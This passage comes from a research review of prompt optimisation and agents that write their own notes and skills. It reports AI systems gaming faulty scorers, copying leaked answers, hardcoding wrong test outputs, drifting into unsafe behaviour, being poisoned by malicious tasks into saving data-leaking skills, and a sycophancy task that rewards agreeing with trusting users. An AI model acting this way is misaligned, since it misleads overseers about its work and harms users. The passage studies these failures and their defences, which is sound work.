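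### A false instruction that raised accuracy

In Web of Lies, people accuse one another of lying or vouch for one another, and the solver must decide whether each of three people tells the truth. The answer for each is yes or no, or occasionally unknown if the statements don't settle it. Melcer and colleagues traced the origin of one prompt that did particularly well. In the search that produced it, an LLM critic evaluated the solver's answers, and the reflector worked from the critic's comments.

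1. The solver answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle, Raymond, Murphy and Sima.
2. The critic wrote that the correct answer was yes for all three, and gave a score of 0. This was wrong, because the puzzle left one of the three undetermined.
3. The other two puzzles in the batch had also ended in "unknown" and a score of 0. The reflector concluded that the solver gave up too easily, which was true, and that the puzzles are designed to have definite answers, which was false.
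4. The new prompt repeated the false claim and told the solver to avoid concluding "unknown" prematurely. Two rounds later, the puzzles were "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" and the solver must never accept "unknown" prematurely.

The finished prompt had eight sections. The researchers tested it with each section removed and then tested each section alone, five times each. Only the section with the false claim clearly affected accuracy.

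An invented example shows how a false instruction can do this. Suppose eight of 100 questions about single people are undetermined. At first the solver answers "unknown" to 35 questions and is right on seven of them. It gives a definite answer to the other 65 and gets 60 right, so its score is 67. Then the prompt bans "unknown". The solver now does more reasoning on the 92 other questions and gets 80 right, which raises its score by 13 points, but its accuracy on the undetermined questions falls from seven out of eight to zero.

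Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, because the prompt improves results on the common answers by sacrificing the rare one. When the reflector received the correct answers directly, it usually wrote softer advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". This advice was more accurate, but the solver often still stopped early and scored lower.

The prompt improved results on correctly labelled test questions, so it would pass a held-out test. Whether to correct it depends on what "unknown" is for. In a puzzle competition, the false instruction wins points and harms nobody. But the contract company might allow a third answer, "refer to a lawyer", for the few clauses that depend on a missing document. An optimiser could then raise the score in the same way, by telling the solver that every clause contains enough information to decide.

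### A rule for deciding what to correct

An error needs correcting if it follows a pattern, if the solver relies on the example for information it lacks, or if the resulting mistakes would be serious even though rare. Other errors can usually stay if most of the remaining examples are sound.

Systematic errors are more likely to need correcting than random ones. Suppose that a solver treats five examples of one rule as votes, and that each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. Wrong labels will outnumber right ones less than 1% of the time. But if one lawyer labelled all five and misread the rule, all five are wrong. Real models do not literally count votes, but *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) found that small models trained on artificial classification tasks could still classify new inputs perfectly when 20% of the labels in their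 context were flipped. To find systematic errors, it helps to sort the examples by rule and read several together, since a bad rationale about automatic renewal can look like a slip until it is read alongside three other bad ones.

If there are only four examples, someone should read them all and fix every error, because deciding which errors are harmless would take longer. With 200 examples, a few scattered, unrelated errors will probably do little harm, and reading a sample from each rule is enough to start with. But the solver relies more on its examples when the context is long, so a mistake repeated in 40 of the 200 is worse than a mistake in one of four.

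**Format or facts.** If the examples only show the solver how to lay out its answer, their content matters less than their consistency. The company can find out by scoring the prompt three times: with no examples, with random labels on the examples, and with the recorded labels. Yoo and colleagues define a ratio for this comparison,

$$\frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}},$$

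which is the share of the examples' benefit that depends on the labels. If the solver gets 32 of the 40 validation clauses right without examples, 34 with random labels and 37 with the recorded ones, the ratio is 3/5, so the labels account for over half the benefit and are worth checking. Differences of two or three clauses are only a rough guide. The test also suits examples without rationales, since a random label beside an intact rationale would create the mismatch that did so much damage in the Auto-CoT experiments. And it cannot reveal the renewal error, because the validation labels contain the same mistake.

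**The cost of rare mistakes.** Average accuracy gives every case the same weight. Suppose the company checks 3,000 clauses a year, 30 of them about automatic renewal, and a bad example makes the solver wrongly accept half of those 30. That is 15 mistakes, or 0.5% of the total, too few for a validation set of 40 clauses to detect reliably. If each mistake ties the company to an unwanted contract worth €5,000, the example costs €75,000 a year. A lawyer could have corrected the example and the label that produced it in ten minutes.

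## Letting agents write their own notes, playbooks and skills

The searches described so far produce one fixed prompt, which people can read before they use it. Some agents instead keep changing their context while they work. Such an agent attempts a task, saves a written lesson, and retrieves it when a similar task arrives. The saved text may be a page of notes, a longer "playbook" of strategies, or a skill, which is a file of instructions for one kind of job.

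A context that an agent keeps rewriting is harder to check than a fixed prompt. The text guiding the thousandth task differs from the text that guided the first, so approving or testing it once covers only one version. The agent also learns from its own earlier work, so one mistake can affect later lessons.

### Notes that the model rewrites after each task

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model a single set of notes to consult and revise. If $M_i$ stands for the notes before task $x_i$, the model first writes an answer $\tilde{y}_i$ and then a new set of notes:

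$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i).$$

Gen is the generator and Cur is the curator. The experiments used the same model for both, with different instructions. The curator isn't given the correct answer, so it has to judge whether the solution worked before it adds a lesson or changes an old one. A second version looks up the three most similar earlier tasks, along with the model's own answers to them, and updates the notes before answering.

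The largest gain came on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the second version. Early on, it wrote a short program that tries every combination, and reused it for later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Claude's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 50.0% with the first version. But it reached 36.7% with the same instructions and the notes left empty, so about half of the gain did not come from the notes.

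Weaker models gained less, and GPT-4o-mini's score on AIME 2024 fell from 16.7% to 13.3% with the second version. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that small models find too few correct solutions to fill the notes with anything useful. Saving everything did not help GPT-4o, which scored 13.3% with all its earlier questions and answers in the context, compared with 20.0% with none of them.

### Context collapse and the separate entries of ACE

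Because the curator rewrites the notes in full, anything it fails to copy is lost. Suzgun and colleagues saw models write that the previous content was "preserved" instead of copying it. Even if each rewrite kept any given entry with 99% probability, about 45% of the entries would be gone after 60 rewrites.

The loss can also happen all at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a test in which agents do chores with simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the context held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the context as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without notes. The researchers call this context collapse. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the risk exists wherever a model has to reproduce a long text to change a small part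 of it.

Their own system, ACE (short for Agentic Context Engineering), never rewrites the whole playbook. It divides the work among three roles:

- The generator attempts the task and points out which existing entries helped or misled it.
- The reflector reads the attempt and draws lessons from what went right and wrong.
- The curator turns those lessons into a few short entries, and ordinary code adds them to the playbook.

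Each entry has its own identifier and two counters, which record how often the generator marked it as helpful or harmful. A further step removes any entry that means nearly the same thing as another.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the AppWorld average from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. ACE still reached 57.2% without labels, because the agent could see whether its code ran. Labelling the figures in financial reports gives no such signal. On that task, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% by learning from labelled training cases, but lowered it to 67.3% when it learned without labels while working through the test.

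Zhang, Hu and colleagues also made the reflector write deliberately harmful lessons on the financial task. Accuracy was 66.7% when it did this at every step and 76.1%, about two points below the normal result, when it did this at every fifth step. A minority of bad entries therefore did little damage, much as a minority of random label errors does. But the other lessons in that test came from correct labels. An agent without labels could make the same mistake every time, and if entries are never deleted from its playbook, all the copies of that mistake would stay there.

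### SkillOpt's small, tested edits

SkillOpt is closer to an ordinary prompt search, since it learns from training cases and finishes with a fixed file. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, limit how much that file can change at once. In each step:

1. The solver attempts a batch of tasks, 40 by default, with the current skill file.
2. A second model reads the failures and successes in small groups and proposes edits, each of which adds, deletes or replaces a passage.
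3. SkillOpt ranks the edits and applies no more than four, a limit that falls to two as the search goes on.
4. It scores the edited file on validation cases and keeps it only if the score rises. A tie counts as a failure.
5. If the score does not rise, the edits go on a list of rejected changes, which the second model reads so that it does not propose them again.

After each full pass through the training cases, the second model also compares how the old and new files performed on the same tasks and adds longer-term advice, which must pass the same validation test.

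SkillOpt had the best or tied-best score in all 52 combinations of model, test set and agent software that Yang and colleagues tried. GPT-5.5's average over six test sets rose from 58.8% without a skill file to 82.3% with one from SkillOpt. With files written by human experts, it averaged about 74%, so nearly two-thirds of the gain was available without a search. SkillOpt's finished files were about 300 to 2,000 tokens long after one to four accepted edits, short enough to read in a few minutes.

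An independent test by Giummarra and colleagues was less favourable to SkillOpt. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits for Qwen3.8-27B. That edit raised the validation score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 62.0 to 77.6, but the score on held-out questions fell by 3.2 points. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an accepted edit raised the validation score by 0.8 points, but the held-out score fell by 6.2. SkillOpt's strict validation test can therefore let bad edits through. On mathematics, SkillOpt raised held-out accuracy by 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.4 for DeepSeek.

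### One wrong lesson over four rounds

Suppose the contract company gives its agent a playbook and lets it keep learning from real contracts. Here, the trouble starts when a lawyer makes a correct decision.

1. A lawyer approves a clause that renews a contract automatically, because another clause lets the company cancel at any time. The agent had rejected the renewal clause. It sees only that clause and the approval, so it saves the note "Automatic renewal is acceptable."
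2. Three more renewal clauses arrive, in contracts with no right to cancel. The agent retrieves the note and accepts all three. The lawyers check only the clauses that the agent rejects, so nobody objects. The agent takes this as success, marks the note as helpful three times, and saves its three attempts.
3. The agent looks for patterns in its saved attempts and writes a broader note, that terms which take effect unless the company objects are standard. It then accepts a clause that lets a supplier raise prices unless the company objects within ten days.
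4. An unwanted renewal comes to light, and a lawyer deletes the first note. The broader note and the three saved attempts remain. The next time the agent summarises its attempts, it writes the renewal rule again.

Deleting the false sentence would have been enough with a fixed prompt. Because this agent writes its own notes, the lawyer also has to find the notes it derived from that sentence and the attempts the sentence influenced. This is practical only if the agent records which notes it read for each task.

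### Evidence that agents copy their own mistakes

The second round of the example has good experimental support. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents: one that wrote code to query medical records, one that planned a car's path, and one that identified attacks on a network. All three saved whole attempts instead of lessons, and for each new task they retrieved the attempts at the most similar tasks. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was right.

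The driving agent succeeded on 40.5% of cases with a fixed set of 180 good records. When it also saved every attempt of its own, its success rate fell to 32.5%. Xiong and colleagues then let it retrieve the same records with the correct path in place of its own. The agent immediately did better, and the gap grew as it worked through more cases, which suggests that errors in the records caused at least part of the loss and that their effect accumulated.

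In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) found that agents did worse on average when they saved lessons from their attempts. Across nine combinations of model and test set, agents averaged 53.5% when they saved only their attempts, 49.0% when they saved only lessons, and 49.3% when they saved both. The researchers' alternative, which averaged 59.9%, is to save the attempts, write new guidance for a task when that seems useful, and discard the guidance afterwards. When they changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later, discarding it scored 3.3 to 28.0 points higher in all four settings.

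Wang and colleagues also suspect that deleted errors come back, as in the fourth round of the example, but the evidence is weaker. They flagged a lesson as bad if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it retrieved that lesson. In most of six settings, lessons drawn from attempts that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But those tasks may have been harder, and the paper doesn't give the number of lessons behind each rate.

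A single wrong skill may do little direct harm. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Wang and colleagues found that an agent succeeded on 23% with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. With incorrect skills, the agent completed about one task fewer than with none, and about six fewer than with correct ones.

### Harmful drift

An agent's notes can also change its behaviour in ways that its tasks do not measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing, then asked it to write harmful software. With the strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

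They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the drop precisely, but the example shows how an agent can turn one highly rated mistake into a policy.

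In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, no one was trying to corrupt the agent. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some tasks are malicious. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside server, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone requests the standard scripts for a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the same leak.

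The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, they alternated malicious and harmless tasks, then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three final harmless tasks. They tried 21 combinations of agent and learning method, including SkillOpt. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks. Learning made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations but also more likely to complete malicious ones in 17, so a company that looked only at task scores would often have seen an improvement. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because half of the learning tasks were malicious and the researchers chose kinds of task known to produce unsafe skills. The results are also limited to one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

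### Deleting, checking and reviewing entries

One remedy is to delete entries that turn out badly. In the version that Xiong and colleagues tested, an entry goes if the agent has retrieved it more than $n$ times and its average result is too low:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j \le \beta, \qquad m > n,$$

where $m$ is the number of retrievals, $u_j$ is the score of the attempt that used the entry on the $j$th occasion, and $\beta$ is the threshold. Another remedy is to check each attempt before saving it. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent got right under both.

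| What the agent saved | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion by outcome | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Attempts that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion by outcome | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

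Checking entries before saving them helped more than deleting them afterwards, and the quality of the check mattered a lot. Deletion helped all three agents when their work was scored against correct answers, but it made two of them worse when a model did the scoring, because the model sometimes gave low scores to good work. Deletion also happens only after an entry has done some damage. It would never have removed the renewal note, because the agent counted every use of the note as a success.

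Checks by a model can still be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before an online-shopping agent saved it, which raised the agent's success from 38.7% to 46.0%. Mao and colleagues added a model that marks unsafe passages in each new skill and another that can only delete or narrow them. They also made the agent prefer low-risk skills when retrieving. With one of their agents, harm in the final tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The edits also removed some steps that harmless tasks needed, so they built a second version that tests each edit on harmless tasks. It lost little of the reduction in harm. Only telling an agent to treat its memories as references had a weaker effect. In the test by Shao and colleagues, it raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%.

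The contract company's checker would need access to the purchasing rules, because a model that saw only the clause, the approval and the new note would probably accept the note. If the model could look up the rule on renewal, it should flag the note.

None of these studies tested periodic review by people. Xiong and colleagues describe their strictest check as human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing outputs with the correct answers, so their result shows what a reviewer who rarely made mistakes might achieve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that experts can remove wrong entries from a readable playbook, but they don't establish how many of those entries experts would notice.

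Frequent review reduces the number of clauses that a wrong note affects. At 30 renewal clauses a year, a wrong note that appears at a random time and stays until the next review will affect about 15 of them on average if reviews are yearly, but only one or two if they are monthly. A monthly reviewer can also read just the entries added since the last review, starting with those the agent retrieves most. When an entry is wrong, the reviewer should remove the attempts and later notes that depend on it, or restore a copy of the playbook saved before it appeared.

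## When the search exploits faults in the scorer

Unlike a gain from luck, which tends to disappear on new cases, a gain from a fault in the scorer lasts as long as the fault does. One wrong verdict in a hundred hardly affects an average, but if some wording of the prompt reliably produces wrong verdicts in its favour, a search that tries that wording will tend to keep it.

### What counts as reward hacking

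Write $\hat{S}(p)$ for the average score of prompt $p$, and $Q(p)$ for the quality of its outputs as an independent expert would assess it. Replacing $p$ with $p'$ is reward hacking if

$$\hat{S}(p') > \hat{S}(p) \quad \text{while} \quad Q(p') \le Q(p).$$

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a rising score with falling quality as the typical sign of an exploit, but also counts exploits that leave quality unchanged. The optimiser can exploit a fault without detecting it.

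Prompt D, the contract company's prompt that accepts automatic renewal, meets this definition. It scored 20 points higher than its parent but was no more accurate under the purchasing rules.

Whether a change counts as hacking depends on what $Q$ measures. The instruction against answering "unknown", which Melcer and colleagues traced, raised average accuracy, so it is hacking only for someone who gives the rare answers more weight than the average does.

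Some faults are harmless. A judge that adds half a point to every output still ranks the prompts correctly. Faults that favour some outputs over others cause trouble, and few scorers are free of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains these faults as a result of compression. A scorer reduces many requirements to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same mark, and optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce.

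If a prompt exploits faults in the scorer, testing it on new cases will not expose the problem when the same scorer marks them. Wahi distinguishes independent inputs, which can show that a prompt has memorised cases, from an independent evaluator, which can show that it is tuned to the first evaluator's quirks.

### What is different about prompts

Wahi's paper compares three methods that a faulty score can guide. Training changes the model's weights. Selection leaves the model unchanged, draws several answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score. Prompt optimisation changes the text the model reads.

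When a scorer is used only to select answers, any fault in it has to be exploited again for each answer. A sentence accepted into a prompt affects every later input, so one false line about renewal can change the company's decision on all 30 renewal clauses that arrive in a year. Training can spread a fault just as widely, and the weights are hard to interpret, whereas anyone can read a sentence in a prompt, compare it with the previous version and delete it.

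Being able to read a sentence does not mean being able to predict what it will do. One line can change a model's behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may change little. For selection there is at least a known limit. If the system returns the best of $n$ answers, its behaviour differs from the model's ordinary behaviour by at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For 16 answers that is about 1.8. A cap on the number or length of edits gives no such guarantee for a prompt.

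Even a tight limit on behaviour protects only against some faults. Wahi illustrates this with a made-up model that can give just five answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Mark from scorer A | Mark from scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

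The model's average quality is 0.31. Scorer A overrates two answers that are poor but rare. Returning the answer it scores highest out of eight raises true quality to 0.68, because that answer is usually c. Returning the highest-scoring of a thousand lowers true quality to 0.10, because e is almost always among them and scores highest. Wahi's stand-in for prompt optimisation can only shift the probabilities a limited distance in one direction, so it cannot shift them all the way to e, and true quality ends at 0.60.

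Scorer B overrates the answer that the model already gives half the time. The same limited shift now raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. These figures come from arithmetic, not from running a language model, and real prompts may not behave like the stand-in. But they show that keeping changes small does not protect against a faulty scorer when it overrates something close to what the model already does.

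### Failures in production searches

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the fullest account of reward hacking in prompt searches. It describes months of running optimisers on ten sets of cases, nine made up of legal and commercial documents and one of codebases. A later section covers the safeguards that came out of this work.

The numbers in Wahi's field report are weak. One person collected them, using a single family of models. The sets held between 9 and 100 cases, most of them fewer than 20. Each pass rate comes from one run, although repeating a run usually changed the result by no more than one case. The data are private. Wahi also recorded failures as they came up, so the list is little evidence of how common they are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, and the mechanisms here differ enough for that advice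 to apply. The report is useful for the mechanisms it describes, most of which a reader can check by following the steps.

**Inverted labels.** A program turned reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had commented that it broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required but was labelled compliant, so the agent was marked wrong for correctly reporting the omission. The optimiser treated this correct answer as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

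This wrong label was easy to satisfy, unlike those that Melcer and colleagues tested, because a single deletion was enough. Anyone who read the label alongside the reviewer's comment would have seen that the two did not match.

Wahi was also tuning a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5, using mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then wrote loose prose without any of the expected ratings. The program that read this output silently entered a 3 for every missing rating. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search chose the placeholder over the real rubric.

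Suppose, for example, that experts rate four codebases 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them correctly but scores each one point too high, so its mean error is 1. Giving every codebase a 3 reduces the mean error to 0.75 but doesn't distinguish between them. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the empty rubric, although a table in the same paper lists it among the automatic rejections.

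A fault in the scorer can also lower a good prompt's score. One edit changed an agent's output format from a single record to a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring program crashed on the list, which could give the prompt a score of zero.

**A rigid rule for quotations.** Fixed scoring rules have exploitable faults too. In the compliance sets, the agent had to quote the offending passage, and the scorer compared its quotation $A$ with the reviewer's passage $B$:

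$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \ge 0.5,$$

which is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either. The rule failed agents that quoted only the operative sentence, although human readers accepted those answers. Suppose that a reviewer marked 40 words, all different, and the agent quotes the 15 that matter. The overlap is 15/40, or 0.375, and the answer fails. If the agent copies the entire 70-word clause instead, the overlap is 40/70, or 0.57, and it passes. A search under this rule would tend to favour prompts that ask for longer quotations, whether or not the lawyers want them.

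Another judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. Through trial and error, the optimiser began making the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording, which may go too far. The judge had also failed a correct explanation because it lacked a stock phrase, so some of the explanations it failed at first may have been sound. Precision in finding defects does not measure how well the agent explains them. The percentages are also hard to compare, because they may cover different numbers of answers. None of the compliance sets has more than 19 cases, so if both figures come from one of them, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out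 of 10 or 12 out of 15. Even so, the 80% is no evidence that the agent had become better at reading contracts.

**Stored answers.** In some early runs, agents could reach files left over from previous evaluations, which contained the expected answers. On a set of 47 contract cases, they scored 100%, while the same agent without access scored 68.1%. Across six sets, the runs with access all scored 100%, and those without scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The perfect score on the 47 cases showed that the agent had used the stored answers, because one case mistakenly required it to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, which no agent would have done from reading the contract alone.

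Nobody planted these faults deliberately. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined deliberate tampering with a search and found that manipulated feedback does more damage than harmful queries.

On Wahi's largest set, by contrast, a search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. The similar gains suggest that the prompt had not just memorised the training cases, although 10.5 points is only two of the 19 held-out cases. They are weaker evidence that the scorer was sound, because an LLM judge marked both groups, and a prompt that only exploited the judge's biases would also have improved on both.

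### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi tried to correct the judge of codebases, which was too generous, by writing it a better prompt. The judge had scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, where a human expert gave 1, although the service kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. It also gave a 4 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and its assessment described the error handling favourably, as defensive. Its assessments covered the relevant code but judged it wrongly, so an instruction to look more carefully would not have helped.

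The table shows the six rounds of tuning on 54 codebases. Exact agreement is the share of codebases where the judge's rating equalled the reference rating.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps to verify the score | 44.4% | 0.65 |
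| 5 | Score caps for subscriptions left open | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric achieved nothing. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric alone and only made the judge write its rationale before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that a judge that has already written a score goes on to justify it. Putting the rationale first prevents this, whereas a judge can ignore an instruction to be strict.

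The result is plausible but small. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is five more matches, from 23 to 28, and the original rubric had 25. Even if no other codebase's result changed, five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. Liu, Xia and colleagues provide better support, because they got a much larger gain by moving a solver's reasoning ahead of its answer.

The reference ratings are a further weakness. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 codebases. A model tuned to agree with those engineers rated the other 39, so the table mostly shows how well one model agreed with another. Wahi acknowledges this and adds that the alternative was no benchmark. The judge's prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 codebases used to tune it. If these are the same 15 that the engineers rated, the judge matched 12 of the engineers' ratings and 16 of the model's 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes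 the drop to overfitting, but some of it may come from the switch from engineers' ratings to a model's.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that when a judge has no reference answer, its ability to grade a task is limited by its ability to do the task. A judge grading against purchasing rules it has never seen will be guessing, however well its prompt is worded, unless somebody gives it the rules.

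### Reward hacking within a conversation

Reward hacking can also happen without any lasting change to a prompt. A model that revises its work over several rounds of feedback can end up satisfying the feedback instead of the person who wanted the work. Researchers began calling this in-context reward hacking in 2024.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues started with 23 college application essays. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, another rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. Three human graders then scored each version with the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same series.

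The judge's scores rose well above the human graders' scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A third copy of the model that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human graders', so the gap was not simply due to the model scoring essays too high in general. The gap appeared when the writer and the judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds, and was not significant when they had seen different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

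With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end. Both models are now very old. A prompt search also has an advantage over this set-up, because its judge usually marks each output without seeing the earlier attempts, much as the third copy did. A team loses that advantage if it lets the judge and the reflector share a running conversation to save effort.

Newer models still follow bad feedback. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models some wrong test results while they were writing programs over several rounds. In one example, a model's first program passed all 16 hidden tests and both of the correct visible tests, but failed two visible tests that were wrong. The model saw one of these failures and changed its program to pass that test. The new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models gave up correct programs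 in this way, and some wrote the wrong answers directly into the code. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Guidelines that leak the answer

A search can also cheat by passing the answer along. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, wanted to generate advice that helps people write complete requests. A guideline for programming tasks, for example, might remind the user to say what should happen when a list is empty. Testing thousands of guidelines on real users would be too expensive, so a model played the user:

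1. The model receives a vague request, the guideline and the reference answer. The answer stands in for everything that a real user would know but forget to mention.
2. It writes a fuller request.
3. The solver sees only the fuller request and attempts the task.
4. The guideline scores well if the solver's answer is correct, and GEPA uses the scores to improve the guideline.

The easiest way to get a high score is to put the answer in the request. The model had instructions not to do this, but when nothing else prevented it, the optimiser drifted towards guidelines that caused it. One guideline required the model to describe the key steps of the reference program, including its loop limits and whether it used "less than" or "less than or equal to", leaving the solver little to work out.

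Richter and colleagues added a filter to stop this. Let $\rho_n$, $a_n$ and $q_n$ be the sets of all six-character sequences in the fuller request, the reference answer and the original request. The filter measures

$$\lambda = \frac{|(\rho_n \cap a_n) \setminus q_n|}{|a_n \setminus q_n|},$$

the share of the answer's own text that has turned up in the fuller request. It rejects requests above a threshold, which the researchers set so that almost no properly complete request would fail. It also rejects phrases such as "The correct answer is". But the filter misses an answer in different words, as the researchers point out.

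Richter and colleagues read the finished guidelines and found no sign of leaked answers. On mathematics and medicine, another model could reconstruct the answers no more easily from requests written under the guideline than from the complete originals. The programming results are harder to interpret. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the solver got 33.9% of the tasks right from vague requests, 77.0% from the complete originals, and 87.6% from requests written under the guideline. The researchers attribute the higher score to gaps in the originals. For instance, one task requires a function to return nothing for an empty string, but its description doesn't mention this.

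That is a fair explanation, but leaked answers would produce the same result. The finished programming guideline still calls for "the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer", including its loops and early returns. The filter was supposed to prevent a guideline much like this one. A real user who doesn't yet have the program could not follow that advice, and the study did not test real users.

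A held-out test would not settle the matter, because the model playing the user had the reference answers to the test cases too. Ordinary prompt searches are safer in this respect, because copying an answer into the prompt helps only if the same question comes up again. *P^2O* (2026), which uses GEPA to help train a model on hard mathematics problems, argues that leaked answers cannot explain its gains. The reflector received answers from fewer than 300 of 1,680 training problems, a new prompt had to do better on 300 other problems, and the final tests used different problems and no optimised prompt.

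Writing what the scorer rewards into the prompt raises the score on every question. In one of Zhou and Cheng's searches, some mathematics problems came with an instruction to write the letter of the answer five times. The scorer required the letter to appear just once, and the optimised prompt contained an instruction to ignore the request for repetition.

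## Reading an optimised prompt for errors

The main safety argument for prompt optimisation is that the model's weights stay the same, so whatever the search has learned must be somewhere in the prompt, where people can read it. Anyone who read prompt D would find the sentence that accepts automatic renewal. If the same rule had been trained into a model's weights, nobody could find it by reading them.

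*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tests this argument on reward hacking, in which a model exploits its scorer. People usually try to catch a trained model doing this by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but the paper describes several weaknesses in that approach. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and others may write reasoning that nobody can follow. A model can also make a simple decision in one step without writing it down. The reasoning covers only the current task, so a strategy for unusual inputs stays hidden until the model receives one. Someone who spots a bad strategy in the reasoning cannot edit it out of the weights. A prompt, by contrast, covers every input in one text that people can edit.

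### Three tasks with a built-in exploit

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. For each one, they used GEPA to optimise a system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation) and, separately, trained a model's weights with reinforcement learning.

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Half of them include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model earns the reward by following the hint where there is one and answering correctly where there isn't.
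- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas, such as whether their tiles are tracking them. Notes from past conversations show that some users follow an AI's advice without question, while others check it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users only.
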